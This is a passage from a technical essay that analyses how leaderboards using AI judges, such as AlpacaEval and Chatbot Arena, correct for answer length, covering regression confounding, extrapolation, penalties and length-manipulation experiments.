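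The proof also suggests a remedy, which is to add pairs of answers that have the same content written at two lengths. Both versions have the same quality, so a judge's preference between them depends only on λ and on the order in which they appear. Xu and colleagues found that adding such pairs made it possible to estimate the coefficient from the verdicts.

### When longer answers are better answers

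Whether *b* is large depends on the answers and on the standard of quality. Hu and colleagues argue that length influences judges mainly through the information in an answer, which would put AlpacaEval close to the "all content" world. They split quality into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", which they measure with conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question. In GPT-4's answers, information mass rose with the number of words.

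When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for detailed, relevant and logically ordered answers, these beat its ordinary answers in 70% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. When they asked for long answers full of broad, unrelated details, its win rate fell well below 50%.

These results make it unlikely that the judge chose answers by word count alone, but they do not show that λ is zero. The prompt for better answers changed both their length and their content, so it does not isolate the effect of length. The unrelated details made the other answers less relevant, and that loss of relevance could have outweighed a real preference for length. In Soumik's pairs, some judges clearly preferred the padded answers to the shorter originals, which suggests that λ is positive for at least some models.

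Lamparth and colleagues describe further evidence from Bu et al. (2025), who tried two ways of removing length from reward models. One balanced the lengths of the training examples, and the other separated length from the rest of the reward. Both weakened the link between length and reward but also made the reward models worse at predicting human preferences. On prompts where the annotators favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. The corrections evidently removed something the annotators cared about, which could have been useful content or length itself.

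Xu and colleagues compared corrected and uncorrected rankings with outside measures of quality, and found that the correction could help or hurt.

| Data | Outside measure of quality | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, one adversarial subset | Human labels | 58% | 86% |
| LLMBar, natural subset | Human labels | 94% | 93% |
| SummEval | Human scores | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar | GPT-4 rankings | 58% | 52% |

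The LLMBar figures are rates of agreement with human labels. The figures for SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, and Nectar, a set of chatbot answers, show what share of the best items each method found.

In the adversarial part of LLMBar, researchers designed the worse answer to look attractive. Human labels favoured the longer answer in only 13% of pairs in the subset shown, but the GPT-4o-mini judge preferred it in 40%. Correcting for length and formatting helped a great deal. But Xu and colleagues used the human labels to fit this correction, and a leaderboard has no such labels. In SummEval, longer summaries tended to have higher human scores, so the correction removed real quality. The Nectar result is weaker evidence because it uses GPT-4's rankings as the standard, and GPT-4 itself rewards detail.

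Xu and colleagues also ran simulations in which they varied the correlation between quality and elaboration. The correction became less useful as the correlation rose, and it began to do harm somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. A weak link between length and quality may therefore be tolerable. This correlation has not been measured on Arena's or AlpacaEval's own prompts, so nobody knows whether the correction helps or harms there.

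In an extreme test on AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but without the extra penalty on the length coefficient, the regression predicted 25.9% at equal length. It attributed losses to length that were caused by missing content.

### What happens at equal length

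Comparing models only on answers of equal length does not avoid the regression's problems. Suppose a terse model spends 50 words on each point and a verbose model spends 125. Both make six points in an average answer, so their average lengths are 300 and 750 words. At 500 words, the terse model has made ten points and the verbose model four, so the comparison is between one of the terse model's most thorough answers and one of the verbose model's least thorough.

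A judge who counts only points would prefer each model about half the time over all prompts, as long as the number of points varies in the same way for both. But when both answers are 500 words long, the terse model's answer makes ten points and the verbose model's makes four, so this judge always chooses the terse model. The judge is not rewarding brevity, although readers who value it may think the terse model deserves to win. Those pairs are unusual cases in which the terse model happened to make many points and the verbose model few.

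This is the collider bias described earlier. When models are chosen at random, the choice of model is unrelated to how much there is to say. Selecting answers of a given length makes the two related, because a terse model needs more content than a verbose one to reach that length.

A regression on all the pairs has the same problem in a milder form. If the two models' numbers of points vary independently with the same spread, a straight-line regression would predict that the terse model makes 4.3 more points than the verbose one at equal length, although the true average difference is zero. In the derivation's notation, *b* is positive here because a model's answer gets longer as it makes more points. Collider bias and omitted-variable bias therefore describe the same failure, and both disappear if nothing unmeasured affects both length and preference.

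### Variation within models and between models

The regression gives each model its own score, which absorbs everything constant about the model, including its usual length. The length coefficient therefore measures whether a model does better on prompts where its answer is longer than usual relative to its opponent's. The adjustment then uses this coefficient, estimated from variation within each model, to correct for differences in usual length between models.

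That step is valid only if both kinds of variation affect the verdict for the same reason. Two variables are often related differently within individuals than between them. A typist makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual, but fast typists generally make fewer mistakes than slow ones. Someone who used the within-typist relationship to correct for differences in speed between typists would rank them wrongly.

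To see the consequences for a leaderboard, let *h* be a model's usual length difference from its opponents and Q̄ its average quality difference. Its average log-odds are then λh + κQ̄. Let *b*ᵥ be the extra quality that accompanies extra length *within* the model's own answers, from one prompt to another. The length coefficient is λ + κ*b*ᵥ, and subtracting it *h* times gives

adjusted log-odds = λh + κQ̄ − (λ + κ*b*ᵥ)h = κQ̄ − κ*b*ᵥh.

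Length control removes the judge's preference for length, as intended. It leaves the model's quality minus a penalty, whose size depends on why the model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt.

Suppose a model is exactly as good as its opponents but pads all its answers by one standard deviation. It would win 50% of the time if judged on quality alone. The table shows what the adjustment would do in two invented cases.

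| | Answers are longer when there is more to say | Answers are longer when the model is struggling |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's taste for length, λ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Content that comes with length within the model, κ*b*ᵥ | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Length coefficient | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Raw win rate | 52% | 62% |
| Adjusted win rate | 40% | 60% |
| Win rate on quality alone | 50% | 50% |

In the first case, the padding barely influences the judge, but the regression estimates a large length effect from other variation in length. The adjustment therefore deducts far too much and makes an average model look poor. In the second case, the judge strongly favours length, but the model's longest answers are also its worst, so the regression captures little of that preference. The adjustment removes only two of the 12 points gained from padding.

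This problem can affect both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, which reflects whatever made that model's answers longer or shorter. Arena's shared coefficient averages over many models, but averaging will not remove the effect of extra content if most of them write more when there is more to say.

### Is controlling for prompt difficulty enough?

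A defender of the adjustment could reply that length varies mainly because prompts differ, and that the comparison already accounts for this because both models answer the same prompt. If a request for a full guide makes both answers longer and better to the same degree, the differences in length and quality between them stay the same. AlpacaEval also accounts for prompts through its instruction term, which describes how hard each instruction is for the baseline.

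This defence is partly right. In the example with the terse and verbose models, the bias arose because each model's number of points varied independently. If the prompt alone determined how many points an answer contained, both models would make the same number, and the verbose model would use more words to make them. The judge who counts points would then have no preference, and the regression would find no length effect. The instruction term can also help with prompts that affect the two models differently. If GPT-4 Turbo is weak on a group of instructions where other models tend to write long answers, a regression without the term would attribute some of that weakness to the length of those answers.

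But difficulty is a property of the prompt, and the central assumption can fail because answers to the same prompt differ. In the rice example, the question was equally difficult whether or not an answer included the warning about warm rice, so the regression cannot use a difficulty score to distinguish answers with the warning from those without it.

A single difficulty score may not describe a prompt well. Two instructions can be equally hard for the baseline even if one asks for a date and the other for an essay. Extra words are probably padding when the answer is a date, but may well be useful in an essay. AlpacaEval's regression would treat the extra words alike in both cases, because it gives a model the same length coefficient on every instruction.

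*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the length effect remains in answers to medical questions after accounting completely for the prompt. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the sources hidden. The analysis compares answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and adjusts for which model wrote each answer and the order in which the answers were presented.

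Doubling the length of an answer was associated with a rank 1.31 places better (95% interval 1.20 to 1.43). In simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient, the improvement ranged from 1.66 to 3.00 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. Differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain these results, because every comparison was within a question. The models' average abilities cannot explain them either. Ansari and colleagues do not claim to know whether the judges were rewarding added detail, unnecessary verbosity or both. Completeness was one of the five criteria in the judges' instructions, so a longer answer could have deserved its better rank because it was more complete. A physician review that might have helped settle the question was still incomplete.

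Even having one model answer one question a hundred times would not be enough to isolate the effect of length. The model and prompt would be fixed, but some answers would include a chain-of-thought explanation and others would not. Those with the explanation would tend to be longer and more often correct, as in LMSYS's counterexample.

The remaining option is to measure the answers in more detail. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) studies how to estimate the effect of one feature of a text when the rest of the text also matters. An incomplete description of the rest leads to omitted-variable bias, so the description needs high "fidelity". But a more detailed description also makes it harder to find texts that differ in the chosen feature and are otherwise comparable. This trade-off is especially difficult for length, because a description detailed enough to record every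 useful point in an answer would also largely determine the answer's length.

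## Overlap, curve shape and regularisation

A length-controlled score can be wrong even if nothing unmeasured affects both the length of an answer and the judge's preference. A model may never have written answers of the length at which the leaderboard compares it, in which case the regression extrapolates how such answers would have done. The result depends on the curve, the coefficient and the penalty that the analyst chose.

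### Models that never match the baseline's length

On AlpacaEval, the overlap condition requires a model to produce some answers about as long as GPT-4 Turbo's on each kind of prompt. If a model matches GPT-4 Turbo's length on factual questions but always writes essays twice as long, we have no evidence about how it would do with shorter essays.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in an appendix to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval does not check for overlap. They had trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in twenty ways, and they suspected that the length-controlled score was too high for one model, which had learned to imitate a stronger model's answers. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 6.99 points, while its answers grew by 1,883 characters on average. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, its best version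 gained only 2.45 points.

The case is suggestive but not conclusive. On a later set of MixEval-Hard questions, the same model gained 5.05 points, which was among the better results in the study. Another model gained even more on AlpacaEval (7.63 points) with only 386 extra characters, so a large adjusted gain did not require much longer answers. The judge may also have scored the first model higher for imitating a stronger model's style.

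An average length cannot show whether overlap holds. Suppose a model's answers are on average 1,900 characters longer than the baseline's. If the differences in length follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2,500 characters, more than a fifth of the answers are no longer than the baseline's. If the standard deviation is 500, almost none are. Leaderboards that publish only average lengths therefore omit the spread of these differences, which readers need to judge the adjustment.

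Measuring quality does not help isolate the effect of length if the two almost coincide. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of collecting human judgements, used outputs of three known quality levels. The longer output was also the better one in 99.3% of the original comparisons, although people preferred the better one only 66.9% of the time. An analyst could add the quality level to a regression on these votes, but the regression could hardly separate a preference for length from a preference for quality, because the longer output was so rarely the worse one.

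### Extrapolating along the tanh curve

A model's answers can all be longer than the baseline's. For example, the baseline might always write 1,000 characters, while the model writes 1,500 on half of the instructions and 2,500 on the other half. The gaps are then 500 and 1,500 characters, with a standard deviation of 500, so the model's answers are 1 standard deviation longer on half of the instructions and 3 standard deviations longer on the rest.

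AlpacaEval's tanh curve turns these gaps into 0.762 and 0.995. Let the log-odds of winning be 0.2 at the smaller gap and 0.3 at the larger one, or win rates of 55% and 57%. The length coefficient must then be

φ = 0.1 / (0.995 − 0.762) = 0.43.

Equal length is another 0.762 down the tanh scale, more than three times the distance that the data cover. The predicted log-odds therefore fall by a further 0.43 × 0.762, or 0.33, from 0.2 to −0.13. The raw win rate is 56% and the adjusted one is 47%. The adjusted rate is below 50% because the curve is extrapolated over a range where the model has no answers.

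Other curves pass through the same two points. The table shows four of them applied to this model alone. One is the logarithm of the length ratio, which *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses in a regression for model judges.

| Measure of length | Used by | Predicted win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Difference, flattened by tanh | AlpacaEval | 47% |
| Difference, straight line | Scale AI | 54% |
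| Difference divided by combined length | Chatbot Arena | 53% |
| Logarithm of the length ratio | OSCAR | 53% |

All four fit the verdicts perfectly. The tanh curve gives the lowest figure because it is steepest around zero and nearly flat beyond two standard deviations, so a small slope in the flat part implies a large effect in the steep part.

Even an analyst who was certain that the tanh curve was correct would learn little from this model. With 805 simple wins and losses and no regularisation penalty, the 95% interval for the equal-length win rate would be about 23% to 72%. AlpacaEval's judge gives probabilities, which usually vary less than wins and losses, so the real interval would probably be narrower.

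Actual answers come in more than two lengths, so verdicts could in principle favour one length curve over another, but in practice the differences are small. Liu and colleagues tested how well several regressions predicted model judges' unseen verdicts on four datasets. Adding a length term to a regression on model scores and judge sensitivity lowered the prediction error (cross-entropy) by 1% at most, whereas adding a term for answer order lowered it by 14% to 23%. If including length at all improves prediction so little, verdicts will rarely show which length curve is right.

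One way to avoid extrapolation is to discard the comparisons with large length gaps. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which examines whether leaderboard claims survive a change of judge, did this for AlpacaEval. It kept only answers within 25% of the baseline's length and also fitted a logistic adjustment for each model. Both methods supported the claim that Qwen3-Next-80B beats the larger Qwen3-235B, for all three judges, even though the winner wrote longer answers. With Haiku as the judge, however, Flash-Lite was ahead of Flash on the length-matched answers but behind it after the logistic adjustment.

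Either result could be wrong. The logistic adjustment depends on the assumed shape of its curve. The matched comparison uses only the instructions where a model's response matches the baseline's length, and this subset differs between models, so it may be easier for one model than for the other. When the two methods agree, as they did for the Qwen models, the conclusion at least does not depend on which weakness matters more.

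### Absolute and relative length

The choice of length measure also matters when a leaderboard estimates a coefficient from short answers and applies it to long ones. Suppose most votes compare a 100-token answer with a 200-token one, and the longer answer has an advantage of 0.2 in log-odds. The table shows what this implies for longer answers if the models are otherwise equal.

| Lengths compared (tokens) | Longer answer wins, straight line in tokens | Longer answer wins, relative difference |
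|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 | 55% | 55% |
| 1,000 and 1,100 | 55% | 51% |
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 88% | 55% |

Scale AI's leaderboard uses the first rule, and LMSYS chose the second for Chatbot Arena. In the French votes from Compar:IA, extra length was much more strongly associated with winning among short answers, a pattern closer to the relative rule. But if people reward 1,000 extra tokens more than 100, the relative rule will correct too little for models that write very long answers.

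AlpacaEval's measure is absolute but has no fixed unit, because it divides each length gap by the standard deviation of the model's gaps. For the model in the earlier example, a gap of 500 characters counts as one standard deviation. For a model that sometimes fails to stop and produces very long answers, the standard deviation might be 10,000 characters, and the same gap would count as 0.05. The length term would then barely distinguish most of that model's answers from the baseline's. Something like this could have happened in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiments, where one training run lengthened the average answer by 10,001 characters and another by 12,669.

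### One coefficient for different tasks

A single length coefficient treats extra words alike on every task, whether they are useful detail in an essay or padding around a date.

Suppose half of a leaderboard's prompts are for essays and half are for facts, and one standard deviation of extra length adds 0.6 to the log-odds of winning on essays and nothing on facts. If length varies equally on both tasks, the shared coefficient will be about 0.3. Suppose also that two equally good models each write responses one standard deviation longer than their opponents' on one task and equal in length on the other.

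| | Long on essays | Long on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Average length gap | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average log-odds before adjustment | 0.30 | 0 |
| Deduction for length | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average log-odds after adjustment | 0.15 | −0.15 |

The first model leads by 0.3, or about 52 points on Arena's scale, both before and after the adjustment. The whole lead comes from voters' taste for long essays, but the adjustment removes none of it because the two models have the same average length gap. A separate coefficient for each task would give the models equal scores. AlpacaEval's separate coefficients for each model would not reliably remove the lead, since each one still covers every kind of instruction.

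There is evidence of such differences. Arena dropped style control from its search leaderboard after finding that style had different effects there. Ansari and colleagues measured how much each model favoured its own answers in medical evaluations, and found that even the direction of the length effect differed between tasks. When an answer was twice as long as usual, this self-preference fell by 0.54 on their scale for physicians' questions but rose by between 0.24 and 0.33 in simulated consultations. A single coefficient fitted to both tasks could be near zero even though length had a substantial effect in each.

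The direction of the length effect can also depend on how the analyst measures length. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) used GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to judge simulated interviews, with both told to ignore conversation length. Longer interviews ranked slightly lower, but interviews with longer individual utterances ranked higher, and the second effect was stronger. Controlling for total length would have left the preference for long utterances in place.

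### Coefficients that change without confounding

In a logistic regression, adding a variable that predicts the outcome changes the other coefficients even if the new variable is independent of the other predictors. This property, called non-collapsibility, makes length coefficients from different regressions hard to compare.

In the next example, a model does well on half of all prompts and badly on the other half. One extra unit of length always adds 1 to its log-odds of winning. Long answers are equally common on both kinds of prompt, so the kind of prompt does not confound the effect of length.

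| | Win rate at equal length | Win rate with one extra unit of length | Length coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that suit the model | 88% | 95% | 1 |
| Prompts that do not | 12% | 27% | 1 |
| All prompts together | 50% | 61% | 0.45 |

A regression that includes the kind of prompt gives a length coefficient of 1, and one that leaves it out gives 0.45. Both are unbiased, but the first describes the effect on a given prompt and the second describes the effect on the win rate over all prompts. They differ because the logistic curve is flatter at 88% and 12% than at 50%, so the average win rate rises by only 11 points, compared with 23 points for a model that started at 50% on every prompt.

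Because of non-collapsibility, adding an unrelated predictor moves the other coefficients away from zero. The coefficient for lists in LMSYS's regression moved towards zero when length was added, so non-collapsibility alone cannot explain that fall.

Liu and colleagues show that a regression can greatly underestimate a judge's sensitivity to quality if it omits the judge's preference for the first or second answer. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, its estimated sensitivity to small differences in quality falls to about 36% of the true value, even if each answer appears first equally often. When they tested this prediction on 15 model judges, adding position to the regression raised the estimate for 14 of them. Averaging each judge's verdicts over both orders did not fully fix the problem. For Llama 4 Scout, it left the estimate at 54% of the position-adjusted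 value.

AlpacaEval also randomizes the order of the answers, and its regression has no term for position, so its length coefficient can shrink in the same way. Its published scores are less affected because they are averages of predicted probabilities. In the table above, the average win rates are 50% and 61% whether or not the regression includes a term for the type of prompt.

Chatbot Arena publishes the coefficients themselves, rescaled. If the extra 1 in log-odds came from a better model instead of a longer answer, it would be worth 174 points in a regression that includes the kind of prompt and 78 points in one that does not, yet the win rate would rise from 50% to 61% in both. If Arena added a good measure of prompt difficulty to its regression, the gaps between models' scores could widen even if the models beat one another just as often as before.

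Averaging probabilities can also rank models differently from averaging log-odds. A model with log-odds of 3 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest has average log-odds of 1 and a win rate of 61%. A steadier model with log-odds of 0.6 on every prompt has a lower average but a win rate of 65%. AlpacaEval would rank the steadier model first, while ranking by average log-odds from the same regression would put it second.

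### The truncation attack

In the truncation test described earlier, Dubois and colleagues kept some of GPT-4's strongest answers and cut the rest to a few characters. AlpacaEval's extra penalty on the length coefficient more than halved the inflated score but left it well above the raw win rate.

| Score for the truncated answers | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw | 3.7% |
| Length-controlled, without the penalty | 25.9% |
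| Length-controlled, with the penalty | 12.2% |

The attack works because quality now determines length. Every weak answer is very short, and every answer near the baseline's length was likely to win. Suppose the developer leaves 40 answers intact, and the model wins with 32 of them but with almost none of the other 765. The raw win rate is about 4%. A regression with only a model term and a length term would predict about 80% at equal length, because only the 40 intact answers are near that length.

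The length-balanced win rate, which averages the results for longer and shorter answers, did worse, giving the truncated answers 44.5%. If the short answers won almost no comparisons, the model must have won about 89% of those where its answer was longer, and this small group counted for half of the score.

The attack as tested would not have helped a developer much. The ordinary GPT-4 entries near the top of the March 2024 leaderboard had length-controlled win rates between 30.2% and 50% with their answers intact, so even 25.9% was a poor result. But the experiment shows that the regression can rate ruined answers far too highly. This can also happen without a dishonest developer, because a model that gives a one-line refusal whenever a task is too hard produces the same pattern of short losses and longer wins.

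### What the penalty costs

The penalty discourages large length coefficients, so when length and the model's general weakness could both explain the losses, the fit attributes more of them to weakness. Dubois and colleagues intended the model terms to explain poor performance first and the length term to explain what remained.

The same penalty affects an honest model in proportion to how little the data reveal about its length effect. For a penalty of strength *k* (the usual kind, *k*/2 times the squared coefficient), the result is roughly

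penalized coefficient = unpenalized coefficient × I / (I + k),

where I is the number of verdicts × p(1 − p) × the variance of the length term, and p is the win probability. Take an invented penalty of k = 3. For a model whose length gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero, I is about 79 and the coefficient keeps 96% of its value. For the earlier model that was always 1 or 3 standard deviations longer, I is about 2.7 and the coefficient keeps only 47%.

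That model's adjusted win rate would be 52% instead of 47%. If the tanh curve was right and 47% was the true figure, the penalty has left 5 points in the score that came from the length of the model's answers. A stronger penalty would move the score further towards the raw 56%. A terse model's adjusted win rate would be too low, because the regression treats part of the disadvantage of short answers as a weakness of the model.

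Dubois and colleagues found that the penalty had no perceptible effect on models that were not designed to game the metric. That is plausible for models whose answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the baseline's, but it is less reassuring for a model whose answers are nearly always longer. A weak penalty could leave such a model with an inflated score, which could explain the result that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues doubted.

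As Liu and colleagues point out, when several sets of coefficients predict the verdicts equally well, the penalty rather than the data determines which set is chosen. Only new answers can supply the missing evidence, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest asking a model for shorter or longer ones whenever overlap fails. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) states a maximum length in each prompt, which the baseline's answer already meets. A model that exceeds the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, a judge compares the two answers without seeing the limit.

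This replaces extrapolation with answers that the model wrote under the limit. Their lengths can still differ, since one model may use every permitted word and another only half. The win rate also combines answer quality with the ability to follow a word limit, so the paper separately reports how often each model exceeds it.

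## Experiments that change length on purpose

Researchers can tell a model how much to write, then have its answers judged at lengths it would not otherwise produce. But the instruction may also change the content of the answers, so how much the experiment reveals about length depends on what else changed.

### AlpacaEval's verbosity prompts

Dubois and colleagues tested their adjustment by running six models on AlpacaEval with three prompts: the ordinary prompt, one that asked for "as much detail as possible", and one that asked for the shortest answer that still included the necessary information. The models, the 805 instructions, the baseline's answers and the judge stayed the same.

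| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, verbose | Adjusted, concise | Adjusted, verbose | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 | 78% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 98% |
| gpt4_0613 | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 | 42% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 | 33% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 6.8 | none (it grew by 15%) |

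The last column compares the gaps between the concise and verbose versions in log-odds. For GPT-4 Turbo, the adjustment shrinks the gap from 41 percentage points to 10. This counts in favour of the adjustment, because AlpacaEval fits a length coefficient to each entry separately, and the fitting does not push the concise and verbose scores together.

The remaining 10 points could mean that the concise answers lost useful content, that the adjustment was too small, or both. Suppose the verbose prompt adds *d* units of length and raises the log-odds by *c* through better content. If λ is the judge's taste for length and φ is the length coefficient, then

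remaining gap = c + (λ − φ)d.

GPT-4 Turbo's raw gap is 1.80 in log-odds. The adjustment removes 1.41 and leaves 0.39. If the judge's preference for length contributed exactly 1.41, the remaining 0.39 reflects content lost in the concise answers. If the concise answers lost no content, length contributed the full 1.80 and the adjustment was too small. If length contributed only 0.80 and lost content contributed 1.00, the adjustment was too large. The remaining gap is 0.39 in all three cases.

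The same ambiguity applies to Mixtral, whose gap almost disappears. If its verbose answers were more useful than its concise ones, a correct adjustment should have left some difference between them. Low sensitivity to these prompts therefore does not show that an adjustment is right, since a metric that gave every model 30% would have no sensitivity.

Low sensitivity to length instructions makes the leaderboard harder to game, whatever the reason for it, but it doesn't protect all comparisons equally. With ordinary prompts, gpt4_0613 leads GPT-3.5 Turbo by 11 points after length adjustment. When gpt4_0613 is told to be concise and GPT-3.5 Turbo to be detailed, GPT-3.5 Turbo leads slightly.

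### Separating information from desirability

Hu and colleagues tested desirability and information mass, their two components of quality, in separate experiments.

To test desirability, the researchers asked GPT-4 for biased, inconsistent, illogical or toxic answers while keeping the average conditional entropy, their measure of information, close to that of its ordinary answers. Each of these types lost to the ordinary answers more often than it won, while prompts for relevance or logic raised the win rate. To test information mass, the researchers asked for concise or detailed answers without mentioning any other quality. The concise answers won 16% of comparisons with GPT-4's ordinary ones, and the detailed answers won 66%.

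However, entropy is a poor measure of useful information. An unrelated anecdote is hard to predict from the question, so it can raise entropy without helping the reader. The concise and detailed prompts also changed length and information together, so it is unclear which of the two the judge rewarded.

The answers repeated three times come closer to changing length alone. The GPT-4 judge marked them down, and Llama 3 70B behaved much like GPT-4, but when Hu and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as the judge, the repeated answers had a significantly higher win rate. The weaker judge apparently rewarded length itself, or at least penalized the repetition less.

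Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer every AlpacaEval instruction in each of five word ranges. The table compares these answers with GPT-4's ordinary answers, which average 364 words.

| Words requested | Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
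| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The adjustment works as intended in the second row, where the average lengths almost match and there is little to correct. The last row is more troubling because the adjusted win rate falls by 18 points from the row above, while the raw rate falls by only 4. Hu and colleagues attribute the raw fall to problems such as reduced consistency. Few answers in this range can be as short as GPT-4's ordinary ones, so much of the 18-point fall probably comes from extrapolating the length curve.

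### Comparing answers of matched length

Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca, their alternative to the regression, from the answers written to each word range. It compares each model's answer with a GPT-4 answer to the same instruction from the same 200-word range. For example, a 150-word answer is compared with one of up to 200 words, and a 700-word answer with one of 600 to 800 words.

AdapAlpaca also changes the estimand, because it measures how a model does when GPT-4 roughly matches the model's response lengths, not when the model matches GPT-4's.

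To check both methods, Hu and colleagues recruited 25 professionals and researchers from the technology industry. They divided the 805 comparisons for each prompt into eight parts and gave each part to five people. The "quality" prompt in the table asks for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| Answers tested | Raw, judge | Raw, people | Length-controlled | Matched, judge | Matched, people |
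|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 16.0 | 10.8 | 35.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4, detailed | 65.8 | 61.6 | 54.1 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4, quality | 70.2 | 66.7 | 49.4 | 57.8 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 11.1 | 5.7 | 25.7 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 50.8 | 46.1 | 38.6 | 43.0 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, quality | 56.5 | 53.5 | 42.6 | 50.9 | 51.6 |

Hu and colleagues point out that the length-controlled rate for GPT-4's concise answers is 24 points above the human rate, and conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable. This comparison is unfair because the human rate of 10.8% comes from people who read short answers beside long ones, while the regression predicts a verdict on answers of equal length. We would expect a gap between the two if length mattered to those readers.

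A fairer comparison is between the length-controlled rate and the judge's verdicts on matched answers. For GPT-4, the length-controlled rate is about 1 point lower for detailed answers, 8 points lower for quality-prompted answers and 7 points higher for concise answers. The differences go in the same direction for Llama 3 and a third model, Qwen1.5 72B, so the pattern holds in all nine tests. This would happen if the regression attributed the effect of some useful content to length.

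Imperfect matching could produce the same pattern. A 40-word answer may still face a 180-word one, and the remaining length difference would keep the matched win rate closer to the raw one. Neither explanation fits Llama 3's concise answers, whose win rate with the GPT-4 judge fell from 11.1% to 6.1% when they faced shorter opponents. Those opponents should have been easier to beat, because GPT-4's answers of up to 200 words won only 21% of comparisons with its ordinary answers. The result suggests that the judge's preferences among short answers do not fit on a single scale of quality.

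Matching removes the need for a length coefficient, a curve or extrapolation, because the judge reads real answers of similar length. It also keeps every instruction, whereas discarding pairs of unequal length would select unusual cases. But models are no longer compared with the same answers, since a terse model is compared with answers that GPT-4 had to keep short and a verbose model with answers that GPT-4 had to extend. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting an answer to a length may alter its meaning or quality.

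They also used matching to study direct preference optimization (DPO), which had made the TÜLU 2 family of open models more verbose. The 70-billion-parameter model's average length rose from 184 to 267 words. DPO raised its raw win rate by 8.3 points and its matched win rate by 7.0, so 84% of the gain appears to remain after matching. On the log-odds scale, which allows for the two win rates starting at different levels, the share is 67%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the shares are 68% in points and 53% in log-odds. On either scale, most of the improvement remains when GPT-4's answers are about as long as the model's.

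### Reversing which answer is longer

*JudgmentBench* tests human experts on work where length and quality are hard to separate. Its researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, using instructions about depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance. The answer meant to be better was almost always the longer one.

The researchers then reversed the length difference. They kept each "excellent" answer and had Claude rewrite the weaker one from scratch, with the same quality instructions and a new word target:

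target = 2 × (words in the excellent answer) − (words in the original weaker answer).

If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 500, the new weaker answer would have about 1,500. Twelve lawyers who had judged the original pairs later judged 300 of the altered pairs.

| Excellent answer compared with | Judgements | Win rate before | Win rate after | Drop (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
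| Intermediate answer | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Good answer | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

The excellent answers went from winning most comparisons to losing most of them, although their text had not changed. *JudgmentBench* divides their original advantage into a part associated with length, L, and a remainder, Q. If reversing the length difference changes only the sign of L, then

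win rate before = 50 + Q + L and win rate after = 50 + Q − L.

L is half of the 26.7-point drop, or 13.3 points. The excellent answers' original lead over 50% was 20.3 points, so Q is the remaining 7.0 points. By this calculation, length accounts for about 66% of the lead, and the excellent answers would win 57% of the time at equal length. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the share of the lead not due to length.

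The calculation assumes that tripling a weak answer's length does not improve it. If the extra words improved the answer by *c* points, the drop would be 2L + *c*. With *c* at 10, L would be about 8 and Q about 12, so length would account for only 41% of the original lead. If *c* were 26.7, the lawyers would have had no preference for length. The researchers acknowledge that the result does not separate length bias from substance, since longer answers may contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may have changed quality in other ways.

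In the original votes, the answer meant to be better (excellent, good or intermediate) won 64% of comparisons when the two answers differed in length by at most 337 words, and 66% when they differed by over 960. The lawyers may have responded to which answer was longer, but only weakly to how much longer it was. A regression that assumes every extra word has the same effect would fit that behaviour badly.

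### Rewriting an answer twice

Lengthening an existing answer gives more control than asking for a new one. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to make a text longer or shorter but change nothing else. They then measured how the rewriting changed the scores that several reward models gave.

When GPT-4o rewrote texts to change their length, it also made other changes, such as correcting typos and tidying the prose. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore mixes the effects of length and clean-up. Reber and colleagues instead rewrite the text a second time, back towards its original length, and compare the two rewrites. GPT-4o has edited both, so the effect of the clean-up should cancel out.

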